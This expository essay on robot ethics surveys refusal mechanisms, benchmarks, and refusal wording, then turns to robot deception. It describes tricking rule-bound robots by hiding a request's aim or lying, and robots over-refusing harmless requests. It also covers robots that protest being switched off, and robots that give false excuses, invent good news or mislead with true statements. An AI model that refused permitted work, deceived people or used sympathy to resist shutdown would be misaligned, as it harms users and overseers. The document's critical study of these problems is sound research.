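Such a robot can give the contractor a precise reason for refusing, because every rule in Arkin and colleagues' system carries a record of its origin and a description in ordinary language. But the governor cannot explain why the rule is a good one, or set it aside for a reason its designers did not foresee. If a fence board were the only lever available to free someone from a burning room, the rule would still forbid taking it. The governor can also apply a legally correct rule to mistaken evidence, and would refuse needlessly if it mistook a barn for a chapel. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology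 of the time could not identify targets accurately in most situations, and they tested their prototype in simulation. They expect the design to carry over to homes and hospitals, although they think a richer logic would suit those settings better.

In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) applies the same idea to a much simpler robot, a vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. It follows a decision tree that checks whether an object in its path is an animal and, if so, whether it is small enough to be sucked in. A cat is too big to be in danger, but the machine stops for a ladybird. Bendel attaches a written reason, moral or practical, to each branch and suggests that the manufacturer could print these in the manual, so that a buyer could read the justification for every refusal before taking the machine home. Bendel does all the moral reasoning, and the vacuum cleaner only has to find the right branch.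 That is still not trivial, because other things, such as a piece of pizza, can also be red with spots, so he proposes combining colour, pattern and image recognition.

### Simulating the outcome first

Rules fail when an action has a side effect they don't cover. Alan Winfield's consequence engine instead simulates what would happen if the robot acted. Briggs and colleagues describe a wider family of such programs, which also simulate what nearby people and machines will do, so the robot can prevent indirect harm.

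In the contractor's house, a check of this kind might begin with the robot listing the actions open to it: fetch a board from the van, pull one off the fence, or stay where it is. The robot then uses a model of its surroundings to simulate what would happen after each action. In the fence simulation, the neighbour's dog gets out through the gap and wanders onto the road. The robot scores the predicted outcomes, with a heavy penalty for injuries, and rules out the actions that score badly. Its ordinary controller chooses among the rest.

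This gives the contractor a comparison of what would happen under each option, a kind of reason that the governor cannot provide. He can check and correct the comparison, perhaps by pointing out that the dog is away for the week.

But predicting harm gives the robot no reason to leave the fence alone when taking a board would harm nobody. Suppose the neighbour is abroad and plans to replace the fence anyway. The simulation would show a finished floor and nobody hurt. Taking the board without asking would still be wrong, but the robot could detect that only if its designer had included ownership in the scoring, which amounts to adding a rule. The scoring is also easy to corrupt, as with the robot that Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst made aggressive. The simulation also misses harms that involve anything it leaves out, such as a dog that could escape.

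### Constitutions for language-model robots

A language model can apply rules written in ordinary sentences, whereas governors need theirs in formal logic. A robot "constitution" is a list of such ordinary-language rules that the developer places before each request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, produced a large set of constitutions at Google DeepMind, mostly by having models write the rules.

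They began with pictures of ordinary homes and offices, taken from the viewpoint of a robot or a person at work. A model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator drew it. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the altered scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another program merged thousands of rules into a shorter list, leaving out duplicates and any that conflicted with rules already chosen.

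A model also amended the rules by inventing a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, then rewriting the rule to cover it. For example, a robot following Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The model amended this law by adding a clause about minimising harm.

To check a request, the model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and the instruction. It outputs whether the instruction violates the constitution, along with a reason, a safer alternative and the number of the relevant rule. Given an instruction to leave a kitchen unattended with the stove on, the model called this a fire hazard, cited a rule about hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

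One of the generated constitutions would cover the plank case fairly well. Its rules include respecting other people's property and asking when an instruction is unclear. But another rule is to follow instructions carefully, and the model has to judge which rule matters more.

A robot can misjudge which requests to refuse. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues asked their system whether it was acceptable to use a knife on whatever lay on a chopping board. It approved of cutting a banana but objected to cutting a human hand, citing a rule against harming living things. On another occasion it objected to cutting the banana because it classed bananas as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as alive, which Sermanet and colleagues regard as a moral judgement on which people differ.

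An explained refusal lets anyone see what went wrong with the banana. The person can then reword the rule about fragile items or tell the robot that it does not apply to lunch. Briggs and colleagues criticise systems that learn good conduct purely from examples, because such systems cannot justify a decision by appealing to explicit principles. A constitution only partly answers this criticism, because its principles are written down but the model's interpretation of them is not, and the reason the model gives may not be the real one.

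Sermanet and colleagues measured how well this works with a benchmark called ASIMOV. It pairs scenes and situations with instructions, some of them derived from injury reports in American hospitals, and compares a model's judgments with people's. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the constitution that did best overall. Part of this gain may come from the wording of the question, since the model without a constitution was asked whether an instruction was "undesirable", which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. The paper's main reported figure of 84.3% is lower because it averages in a second set of tests, which imitated a compromised model.

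The constitution that did best overall had 128 rules and ran to about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. Long rules rely on somebody having read them, and hardly anyone could review this set properly. A two-line constitution built on the idea of a good person reached 88.8% in the ordinary tests but did much worse with the compromised model. Rules that short rely on the model's own moral sense. Researchers have already shown on commercial robots that deliberate attacks can defeat limits of this kind.

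The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared six months later in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It tests whether models can estimate how likely and how severe an injury is, whether they respect the physical limits of a particular robot's body, and whether they recognise danger developing in a video. These are closer to the problems a robot faces in a room. Both versions mainly test whether a model recognises danger, but a robot can recognise danger and still carry out the task.

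### Tricking a robot that follows rules

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows how a person can get around a robot's rule by hiding what a request is for. He imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. When the operator tells it to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, the robot refuses. But when the operator has it stand in front of the tower and then tells it to go straight, it knocks the tower down, because nobody has programmed it to work out that moving forward will topple the cans.

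The designer can add that inference, but then needs another for a tower hidden behind the first, and another for a tower that falls onto its neighbour. Each new ability, such as throwing things, multiplies the cases. Even if the designer supplied every inference, the robot might spend all its time checking them. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the consequences that matter without working through all the others.

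The operator can also lie. Briggs's next robot believes whatever it hears, so the operator tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. An improved model trusts its own sensors over the operator's word, but when the operator claims that the owner has given him the tower, which no sensor can check, the robot knocks it down. A third model stops believing anything the operator says once he has given a forbidden order. This prevents the deception, but the robot also can't help an honest person who has mixed up two towers, because it won't believe her when she explains her mistake.

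Briggs concludes that, besides moral rules, a robot needs background knowledge about how the world works and a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another person believes, wants and intends. In his example, the robot should find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order will topple the red tower, and wants it done anyway. It can start by pointing out that going straight will knock the tower over. An operator who had not noticed will apologise, but one who intended it may lie again. Briggs admits that he has no full solution for judging someone's honesty from their own statements.

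He does suggest that the robot could keep updating its estimate of how much to trust its operator, and check more carefully when trust is low. This would be better than the robot that stops listening altogether, because trust that falls gradually can also recover.

The contractor could use both kinds of trick. He might tell the robot to walk to the fence, grip the third board and step backwards. A governor that examined only the last movement would detect only a step backwards. A simulation would do better because it would predict the board coming away. But if he said that the neighbour had offered him the board, the simulation would not help, because whether the robot should refuse would depend on whether he was telling the truth.

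Briggs's robots had only the information a programmer had typed in. Language models learn from text that mentions fences, dogs and falling cans, so a robot that uses one starts with much more background knowledge. It can still be hard for the robot to work out the purpose of a request. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot told to take a photograph to someone, say that everything will be safe if they put $200 in its hand, and come back. This sounds like blackmail in an office, but in an art gallery it could mean that $200 will reserve the picture, so no rule about the words alone could separate the two.

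### Why most refusals could be mistakes

Harmful requests are probably rare, so even a check that is right most of the time can produce mostly wrong refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot receives 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. Its check catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. The robot therefore refuses about 59 requests, and about 50 of those refusals (85%) are mistakes.

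More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are antisocial, *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that it wrongly flags. The chance that a refused request really was antisocial is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the numbers above, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%.

Catching the tenth antisocial request would barely change this, since only 10 of about 60 refusals would then be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the robot wrongly flagged about 0.9% of acceptable requests instead of 5%, half of its refusals would be correct.

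The share of refusals that are correct also depends on the setting, so a designer cannot tell how a check will perform in a home from how it performs among pranksters. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were antisocial, as might happen where teenagers tease a robot in a shopping centre, the same check would catch 90 and wrongly flag 45, so two refusals in three would be correct.

One remedy is to run a second check on everything the first one flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would also flag about 8 of the antisocial requests and 2 or 3 of the acceptable ones, so roughly three-quarters of the refusals would be right. The robot would miss 2 antisocial requests instead of 1. In practice, the second check would often repeat the first one's mistakes, especially if both relied on the same camera.

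An easier remedy is for the robot to ask about a request before refusing it. Fifty-nine questions in 1,000 requests would be a minor nuisance, whereas 50 wrongful refusals could leave someone without water or medicine. Questions help when the robot has misunderstood an honest person, but they do little against liars, and some requests are too urgent for them.

### What language-model robots refuse in tests

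The most widely cited figures come from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which used 750 household tasks for robots in simulated rooms, 450 hazardous and 300 safe. It tested nine ways of getting a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to plan a robot's actions. On hazardous tasks that spelled out what to do, the best one refused 10%, and six of the nine refused none.

Many of the designs' plans for the remaining tasks failed. Yin and colleagues estimated how many of these failures were deliberate by comparing hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar difficulty. In a hypothetical case where a robot completed 70% of the safe tasks and 50% of the hazardous ones it had not refused, they would attribute the 20-point gap to deliberate avoidance. By this measure, no design refused or deliberately failed more than about a quarter of the hazardous tasks. Bad planning prevented more harm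 than caution did, and this protection will weaken as planning improves.

The instructions in these tests did not mention safety, so the results show what the agents did unprompted. A robot seems more likely to apply the permissibility test if its software explicitly prompts it to. Azeem and colleagues had four chatbots available in December 2023 assess tasks for a robot. The chatbots misjudged about a fifth of the tasks when asked to rate only difficulty, and about an eighth when also asked to rate acceptability.

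Of 31 harmful tasks, Microsoft's CoPilot rated one as acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four approved of taking away someone's mobility aid, although nothing in the task suggested that the owner had given permission. The chatbots were more likely to object when a task named a wrong, such as "physical theft", than when it described one, such as collecting people's credit cards. Since Azeem and colleagues ran each test only once, small differences between the chatbots mean little.

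Yin and colleagues found something similar when they worded the same hazard in four ways. The most concrete wording described putting eggs in a microwave and switching it on, and the most abstract was "causing harm to property". One design, LLM-Planner, refused 10% of the most concrete versions and 63% of the most abstract. Briggs's trickster exploits this weakness, since people who want a robot to do something wrong have no reason to describe the request that way.

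Refusing harmful requests doesn't stop a robot from carrying out an acceptable request in a discriminatory way. Azeem and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, by giving them the start of a sentence about a robot's decision and measuring how likely they were to complete it in a harmful way. GPT-3.5 rated people described as "mute" or "gypsy" as untrustworthy partners for a shared task. When a robot needed help to cook dinner, the model almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B would have made a robot look disgusted when it met someone Jewish or Muslim. As with the fence, the problem is how the robot does the job, so checking only the request would miss it.

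A stricter check is the obvious fix, but it can also block safe requests. Yin and colleagues placed a GPT-4 filter between the planner and the robot's controls to block unsafe steps. It stopped some hazardous tasks but also many safe ones, and it hardly helped with long tasks in which the danger was implicit. In Azeem and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT and HuggingChat approved the most harmful tasks and were also the two chatbots that never refused an acceptable one. Azeem and colleagues count a wrong refusal as safe and fail any model that approves even one harmful task. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a general-purpose robot is ready for release, but a robot that refused everything would pass. It is also a poor guide to how well a robot would handle everyday use, where, unlike in SafeAgentBench, most requests are harmless.

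These refusal rates don't describe the robots of late 2026. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey from April, still quotes the 10% figure, which comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Yin and colleagues also tried a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only a slight improvement on hazardous tasks other than the long ones, and argued from this that an agent's design matters more than its model. *SafeMind* (2025) complicates that conclusion with results on the same benchmark using GPT-4o. The LLM-Planner design, which had refused none of the detailed hazardous tasks with GPT-4, refused 37.0% of them with GPT-4o, but its refusals of abstract tasks fell from 31% to 13.3%. Either the model matters more than Yin and colleagues thought or the results are very sensitive to the set-up, so a single percentage is a poor guide to how often robots refuse.

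The evidence from 2026 is more limited and concerns different failures, such as Claude models that misperceived the room and MolmoAct2's inability to refuse in words. Robots like these would benefit less from better rules than from a more accurate view of the room and a way to object.

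## How should a robot say no, and how do people respond?

When a robot refuses a request, the person can drop it, explain it, repeat it or do the job themselves, and their choice may depend on how the robot refused.

### The robot that defended its tower

Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz tested whether a robot's protest changes what people do. In the experiments, as Briggs and colleagues summarise them, participants told a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to knock down towers of coloured soda cans. Each participant first saw the robot finish building the red tower. The robot knocked down the other towers on request, but protested when told to knock down the red one. If the participant insisted, it protested again and eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it gave in and knocked the tower over.

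Nearly everyone who sent the robot to the red tower while other towers remained responded to its protest by sending it to a different one. Most of those who returned to the red tower repeated the order, but about a third to a half gave up while the robot was still refusing. Briggs and Scheutz found the same effect when the robot had not built the tower itself, when it did not look human, and when it communicated in text instead of speech.

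A robot can talk some people out of a request, at least when little depends on it. People might give up less easily on something they badly wanted. Even when only a stack of cans was at stake, at least half of those who returned to the red tower kept going until the robot obeyed.

The experiments show nothing about moral reasoning in robots, because a hidden experimenter controlled the Nao, which had no software for making moral decisions. They also don't show that a moral reason persuaded participants. Some may have felt sorry for the robot, or guessed that the experimenters wanted them to stop.

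Sympathy may explain why people comply when a robot asks not to be switched off. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react when a robot shuts down, cites earlier research in which people hesitated more before switching off a pleasant, intelligent robot than a less agreeable and less intelligent one. It also cites Őrsi and colleagues, who found that people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to comply with such a request. If a protest works because people like the robot, it can work just as well when the robot is wrong, and could stop someone from switching off a machine that has become dangerous.

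### Face threat and the wallet

The Nao eventually complied, which would be unacceptable for a request that a robot should never carry out. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) studied how bluntly a robot should reject requests on moral grounds.

Researchers use an idea from politeness theory called face threat, which is how far a remark damages someone's standing or freedom. "Face" is the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the desire for approval of who one is and what one wants, and negative face is the desire to act without imposition. An order threatens the recipient's negative face. A moral refusal threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, since it implies that they wanted something wrong. It may also threaten their negative face by getting in their way. The size of the threat depends on how much power each person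 has, how close they are and how much is at stake.

People often soften a refusal by saying they would like to help but can't. For a robot, the difference between being unwilling and being unable is less clear, because its designers may have made it incapable of acting on an unethical request. Jackson and colleagues recommend that a robot give its moral reason for refusing even when it also has a physical one, such as a broken gripper. It would be deceptive for the robot to blame its gripper if the gripper worked.

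Jackson and colleagues expected people to prefer a refusal whose face threat matched the seriousness of the request. In an online study, they showed 58 American adults videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaches two students the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper responds with a mild question, such as whether the student is sure he should be asking this, or with a rebuke: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant watched all four combinations of request and response and rated the robot after each.

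| Request | Response | Harshness | Change in likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game hint | Mild question | About right | No clear change |
| Game hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | Clear drop |
| Look in the wallet | Mild question | Not harsh enough | No clear change |
| Look in the wallet | Rebuke | About right | No clear change |

The results fit the prediction, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Jackson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The factor was almost 89,000 for the finding that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, but only 2.7 for the finding that the mild question was not harsh enough for the wallet. They conclude that when a robot is unsure how serious a request is, it should err on the side of mildness.

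This is reasonable advice if the aim is for people to keep liking the robot. But likeability doesn't measure whether the student would leave the wallet alone. The participants were also watching someone else be rebuked, and they saw the robot and the student as near equals. An owner might react worse to a rebuke from his own robot.

The experiment also leaves out a useful kind of refusal, one that is direct without being a reprimand. For example, a robot could say that it will not look in the wallet because the wallet belongs to someone else. The mild question was indirect and the rebuke was both direct and accusing, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of directness and blame. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback, cites earlier research suggesting that people generally prefer robots to refuse inappropriate requests directly and formally.

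A robot that gets its words from a language model may already be direct enough, but too quick to disapprove. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of language models' refusals in text were explicit. About half of the models apologised little or not at all, and none hedged. On average, only 3% of refusals opened with an explanation to soften the refusal. The models leaned towards criticising the request, which is closer to Pepper's rebuke than to its mild question.

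Briggs and colleagues want a robot's wording to depend on how bad the request is, whether the person knew it was wrong, how certain the robot is of what it has seen, and whether its standing in the group allows it to criticise him. They recommend building on a psychological model by Malle and colleagues, in which people blame someone for a harm he caused if he did it on purpose, or if he could and should have prevented it. How much they blame him for an intentional act depends on his reasons. If a contractor sends his robot to take a board from a fence that he wrongly believes is his client's, a correction would be enough. If he knows the fence is the neighbour's, a rebuke would be fairer. The robot often can't tell which is the case, and this is a better reason to start mildly than the risk of being disliked.

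### When a question sounds like consent

If most of the requests a robot finds suspicious are innocent, it makes sense for the robot to ask about them before refusing. But a badly chosen question can make the robot sound willing to do something wrong.

Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to "break her phone" when the robot knows of two women "her" could refer to. Typical dialogue software immediately has the robot ask whether it should break Shauna's phone or Leah's. Separate software checks whether the action is permissible, but only after the person answers. The robot might never break anyone's phone, but asking the question suggests that it would break one of the two. Even if it then refuses to break Leah's phone, it has not said that breaking phones is wrong.

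Jackson and Williams (2019) had earlier tested whether such questions affect people's own judgements, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. A different group of 58 people watched a video in which Pepper explains that a colleague's experiment has been running all night on a laboratory computer. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Half then watched a man tell Pepper to inspect the computer, and the other half watched him tell it to knock the computer over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right.

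When the participants repeated their ratings, those who had watched the knocking-over video had shifted further towards "permissible". The difference between the groups was about one standard deviation, which psychologists usually count as large, and was similar for both questions. Two earlier studies in which people only read the dialogue had found a difference in the same direction.

However, the person's order alone, rather than the robot's question, may have changed people's minds, because the comparison group never heard anyone propose damaging a computer. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this, and also that participants may have got used to the idea. A better comparison would show the same order followed by a refusal. They also didn't test whether a human asking the same question would have influenced people more or less than the robot did, and we can't tell from the ratings whether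 anyone would behave differently around computers afterwards.

In the wallet study, by contrast, the robot's response did not affect people's views on whether it should comply, even though one of the responses was a question. Jackson and colleagues think this is because neither response implied that Pepper was willing to comply. If so, the risk comes from questions about how to carry out a wrong act, such as which computer to knock over, rather than questions about whether the person really wants it done.

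The rule "when unsure, ask" therefore applies more narrowly. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams propose that a robot should check whether each possible meaning of an ambiguous request is permissible before it replies. If it would be wrong to break either woman's phone, the robot can refuse at once without asking which phone the person meant. The contractor's robot should ask whether the neighbour has agreed rather than which board of her fence he wants.

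### Empathy, alternatives and trust

A robot can also soften a refusal by showing concern or offering to do something else. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied both using their Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, which combines a survey with a simulation.

The survey was a vignette study, in which people read and judge short invented scenes. The 54 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, each read ten scenes in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky, such as carrying a crate loaded above its rated capacity. For each scene, the participant saw one of three responses, chosen at random. The robot complied, refused empathically by saying it was worried that someone might get hurt, or refused constructively by offering a safer alternative, such as bringing a dolly to move the crate.

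On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 for compliance, 6.11 for empathic refusal and 6.20 for constructive refusal, so the style of refusal mattered far less to trust than whether the robot refused. Participants rated the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic.

These ratings show that people trust a robot more when it refuses an obviously dangerous request. They don't show that expressing concern or offering an alternative makes a refusal more acceptable, because no participant saw a plain "no". Participants also never saw a robot refuse a harmless request. Such mistakes could be most of the refusals that people meet at home, and they may do more damage to trust. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), which concerns text assistants, suggests that users may read an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence.

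In the simulation, a software agent receives a series of requests, some of them risky, with an imperfect estimate of each one's risk. It also receives readings of the simulated person's trust and mood. The agent can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a neutral explanation, empathically, or constructively. It learns by trial and error, and its reward depends mainly on avoiding accidents and getting work done.

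Kuzmenko and Shvai measured the accuracy of refusals with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the agent refuses most of the requests it should and few of the others. The basic learning agent scored 0.81. When they removed its ability to ask for clarification and propose alternatives, its score fell to 0.46. The number of refusals fell only slightly, from 14.2 to 13.0 per run, which suggests that the agent was now refusing the wrong requests. Accidents rose from 1.7% to 5.0% of risky requests.

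The result supports asking questions, since each clarification in the simulation halves the uncertainty in the agent's risk estimate. But Kuzmenko and Shvai removed clarification and alternatives together, so their separate effects are unknown. The simulation also leaves out the effect Jackson and Williams reported, in which a person takes a robot's question as a sign that it is willing to do something wrong.

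The findings about trust are less informative, because the designers built much of the result into the model. The simulated person's trust rises whenever the robot explains a refusal, even a mistaken one. One learning agent refused 19.2 requests per run, while a simple program that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed level refused 10.6. Of the agent's refusals, 78% were justified, compared with 91% of the program's, yet average trust was 0.98 out of 1 for the agent and 0.26 for the program. The agent also caused far fewer accidents, which helps maintain the simulated person's trust. Still, a real person might lose patience with so many needless refusals, however well the robot explained them. The model also lowers the simulated person's mood after a plain refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai say they took the size of such effects from the survey, but the survey did not include plain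 refusals.

The paper's abstract overstates the safety benefit of action masking, which removes "comply" from the agent's options when the risk is high. It claims that masking "eliminates unsafe compliance", but in the paper's tables the masked agent still had an unsafe-compliance rate of 1.3% in ordinary tests and 8.3% in stress tests, which used unfamiliar simulated people and changed conditions such as noisier estimates of risk. The basic agent, with no mask, had rates of 1.7% and 9.9%, so masking reduced the problem only modestly.

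These percentages understate how often the agents obeyed risky requests, because they count only cases in which obeying led to an accident. A program that always complied had a rate of 70.2%, so about 30% of the risky requests it carried out did no harm. If the same proportion held for the masked agent in ordinary tests, its rate of 1.3% would mean that it obeyed about 1.9% of risky requests.

There is also an apparent mistake in the formula that sets how much risk the robot will accept. The threshold τ is

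τ = τ₀ + *c*₁(1 − trust) + *c*₂(1 − mood),

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Kuzmenko and Shvai state that low trust or a bad mood raises τ and so makes refusal more likely. But their rule-based programs refuse when the estimated risk is above the threshold, so raising it makes refusal less likely. Suppose that τ₀ is 0.5 and both coefficients are 0.2. With a person whose trust and mood are both at 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot refuses a request with a risk of 0.6. If trust and mood both fall to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the robot obeys the same request.

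The published results don't show whether the software contains the same mistake. The program with the adjustable threshold refused 10.7 requests per run, almost exactly as many as the one with the fixed threshold. If the mistake is in the software, it could also affect the F1 scores, because the simulation uses τ to determine which refusals were justified.

Reversing the sign would make the formula match the description, but trust and mood probably should not affect the decision at all. An overloaded crate is equally dangerous whether or not the supervisor likes the robot. His mood is more useful for deciding how the robot should phrase its refusal than for deciding whether it should refuse.

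### Appealing to a rule or to a role

A robot that explains its refusal must choose what kind of reason to give. A norm-based refusal appeals to a shared rule, such as "people should not look through other people's wallets." A role-based refusal appeals to the robot's position in a relationship. For example, Pepper could say that a good tutor doesn't search a student's belongings.

The role-based approach draws on Confucian role ethics, which treats roles and relationships as the basis of people's duties. Briggs and colleagues present it as an alternative to Western theories that centre on the individual. They suggest that robots may need a hybrid approach that combines a set of norms with a network of roles specifying which actions are benevolent for someone in each role.

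A robot can sound less accusing when it refuses by appealing to its role. Briggs and colleagues contrast a robot that says it would be a bad robot if it obeyed with one that calls the person bad for asking. Only the second attacks the person's character. Roles also explain refusals that no general moral rule would support. For instance, the care-home robot can decline to follow a resident to her room and call a colleague instead, because its job is to stay in the common area.

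A robot's role is a less effective reason for refusing when the victim has no relationship with the robot. The contractor's robot is his assistant and, judged by that role alone, should bring him boards. It should leave the fence alone because the fence belongs to the neighbour, whatever the robot's job is. A person with authority over the robot can also change its role. The student could tell Pepper that the lesson is over and that it is now his helper. This would undermine the appeal to being a good tutor, but the wallet still wouldn't be his. A robot should therefore cite the norm when refusing to commit serious wrongs against outsiders, and it can cite its role to explain duties that belong to its job.

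### Refusing by moving away

Software on a screen can refuse only in words or by doing nothing, but a robot can also pull back its arm, turn away or put down what it is holding.

Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, built a fabric-covered robot arm that reacts when someone comes too close. Ten times a second, a sensor measures the person's distance and the software adds to a running total of "dislike", adding more the closer the person is. The total also fades over time. While it stays below a threshold, the arm expresses tolerance, for example by slumping or moving as if breathing deeply. When the total passes the threshold, the arm withdraws, pushes the person away or makes a striking motion, depending on how dominant a personality its designers gave it.

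The threshold also depends on whether an operator has labelled the person a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a partner. A friend who stays 30 centimetres away adds 0.25 at each reading, and 70% of the previous total carries over. The total passes the friend's threshold of 0.75 on the seventh reading, after 0.7 seconds. An acquaintance at the same distance adds about 0.56 at each reading, but the total levels off just below 1.9 and the threshold is 2.0, so the arm tolerates him indefinitely. Yonezawa and colleagues chose these settings because people find it easier to show annoyance to a friend.

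The arm reacts to distance and does not understand requests, so it does not refuse anything in the strict sense. Yonezawa and colleagues report no tests of how people respond to it, but their design does show how a robot might refuse through movement. They warn that a push or a strike must not hurt anyone, and that rejection by a familiar robot could be upsetting, so users should know about the behaviour beforehand.

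A robot that withdraws should usually say why, so that nobody mistakes the movement for a fault. If it is helping someone stand, it should refuse in words and keep supporting the person.

### From videos to robots in the room

Participants in the can-tower experiments interacted with a robot directly, whereas Jackson and colleagues' participants watched videos and Kuzmenko and Shvai's read descriptions. None of the video and vignette studies had more than 58 participants. These studies can show that wording affects how people judge a robot, but they are weak evidence about what people will do when a robot refuses their request at home.

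Physical presence could change the results in either direction. *Polite But Boring?* cites research in which people resisted commanding language more when it came from a text interface than from a robot that also used non-verbal cues, so text-based studies may exaggerate how much people resent a blunt robot. But a rebuke in front of friends may embarrass someone more than it would a stranger watching a video.

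Better phrasing helps only if a robot refuses in the first place, and experiments with physical robots in 2026 found that language models that refuse in conversation often stop refusing when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested six models on a real robot arm. They refused 72% of requests in text but only 18% over 612 trials with the robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the text requests, respectively, but none of the 201 requests they received while controlling the arm. The study did not measure how people reacted.

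Missing information does not explain the drop, because in simulation the models received the same list of objects in both formats. They refused requests involving a brick in 68 of 70 text samples, even though the wording presented the request as a task for a robot. They refused none of the brick requests when they controlled the arm. Not every request followed this pattern. Two Claude models agreed to a request involving a doll every time a user made it in text, yet the doll drew more refusals than any other object when the models controlled the real robot.

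## What counts as deception by a robot?

A robot that refuses a request by claiming its gripper is broken, when the gripper works, deceives the person who asked. Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a care-home robot has a soft body and two large eyes that turn towards whoever is speaking. It fetches drinks and uses a language model to chat. Edith, a resident, talks to it every day. Over a week she might pick up several false beliefs from it, but the robot may not have deceived her each time.

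Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief in someone, but scholars disagree about what else it requires. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson's rough definition, "intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs". On that definition, an attempt that fools nobody is not deception. The psychologist Aldert Vrij, quoted by Tech4Future, also counts failed attempts, but only if they are intentional and come without warning.

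In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher defines robot deception without using the word "intention", since people disagree about whether robots have intentions. He says a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates what people normally expect of such signals and serves an ulterior end. The signal can be speech, movement or appearance, and the end can belong to the robot or to someone else, such as its manufacturer.

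### Error, invention, silence and play

Suppose the robot tells Edith that lunch is fish, because the kitchen forgot to update the menu. She now believes something false, but her belief serves nobody's purpose, so under Danaher's definition the robot has made an error rather than deceived her.

Next, Edith asks whether her daughter rang. The robot has no access to the telephone, yet it answers that she rang at ten and sent her love. A language model can produce such an answer because it has learned to continue a conversation plausibly, and a plausible answer may be false. The wrong menu came from a system that normally gives the right answer, whereas the robot had no information about telephone calls.

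Danaher draws on Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who call reckless disregard for the truth "bullshitting", or "pandering" when it is meant to flatter a particular audience. They count both as deception if there is an ulterior motive. If the robot's makers rewarded answers that pleased residents, and it learned to make up good news as a result, then inventing the call serves the makers' interest in a popular product, even if the robot had no aim of its own. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters that another man sent as his own.

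Whether withholding information is deceptive depends partly on what the robot is expected to disclose. Edith's favourite carer, Maria, has resigned, and nobody has told Edith. If the robot doesn't mention it, she may go on assuming that Maria is on holiday, but residents don't normally expect a drinks robot to announce staff changes. If the robot handed Edith her tablets without mentioning a warning that they were contaminated, its silence would be much closer to deception, because anyone giving them to her ought to tell her. Some definitions explicitly include omissions. One reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* covers cues that misrepresent the world and cues that intentionally leave out details about it.

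If Edith asks when Maria will be back and the robot replies that Maria never works on Tuesdays, it does more than stay silent. The reply is true, but it leads Edith to think that Maria will be in on Wednesday. Isaac and Bridewell call this "paltering", distracting someone with an irrelevant truth.

On Fridays the robot puts on a puppet show with a talking dragon. The residents laugh, and none of them thinks the dragon is real. Sharkey and Sharkey make the same point about magic shows, where audiences can enjoy an illusion they know is a trick. They add that this is less likely with very young children or older people with cognitive limitations. If one resident did think the dragon was alive, the show would mislead her, even though it would still be open pretence for everyone else.

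### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about.

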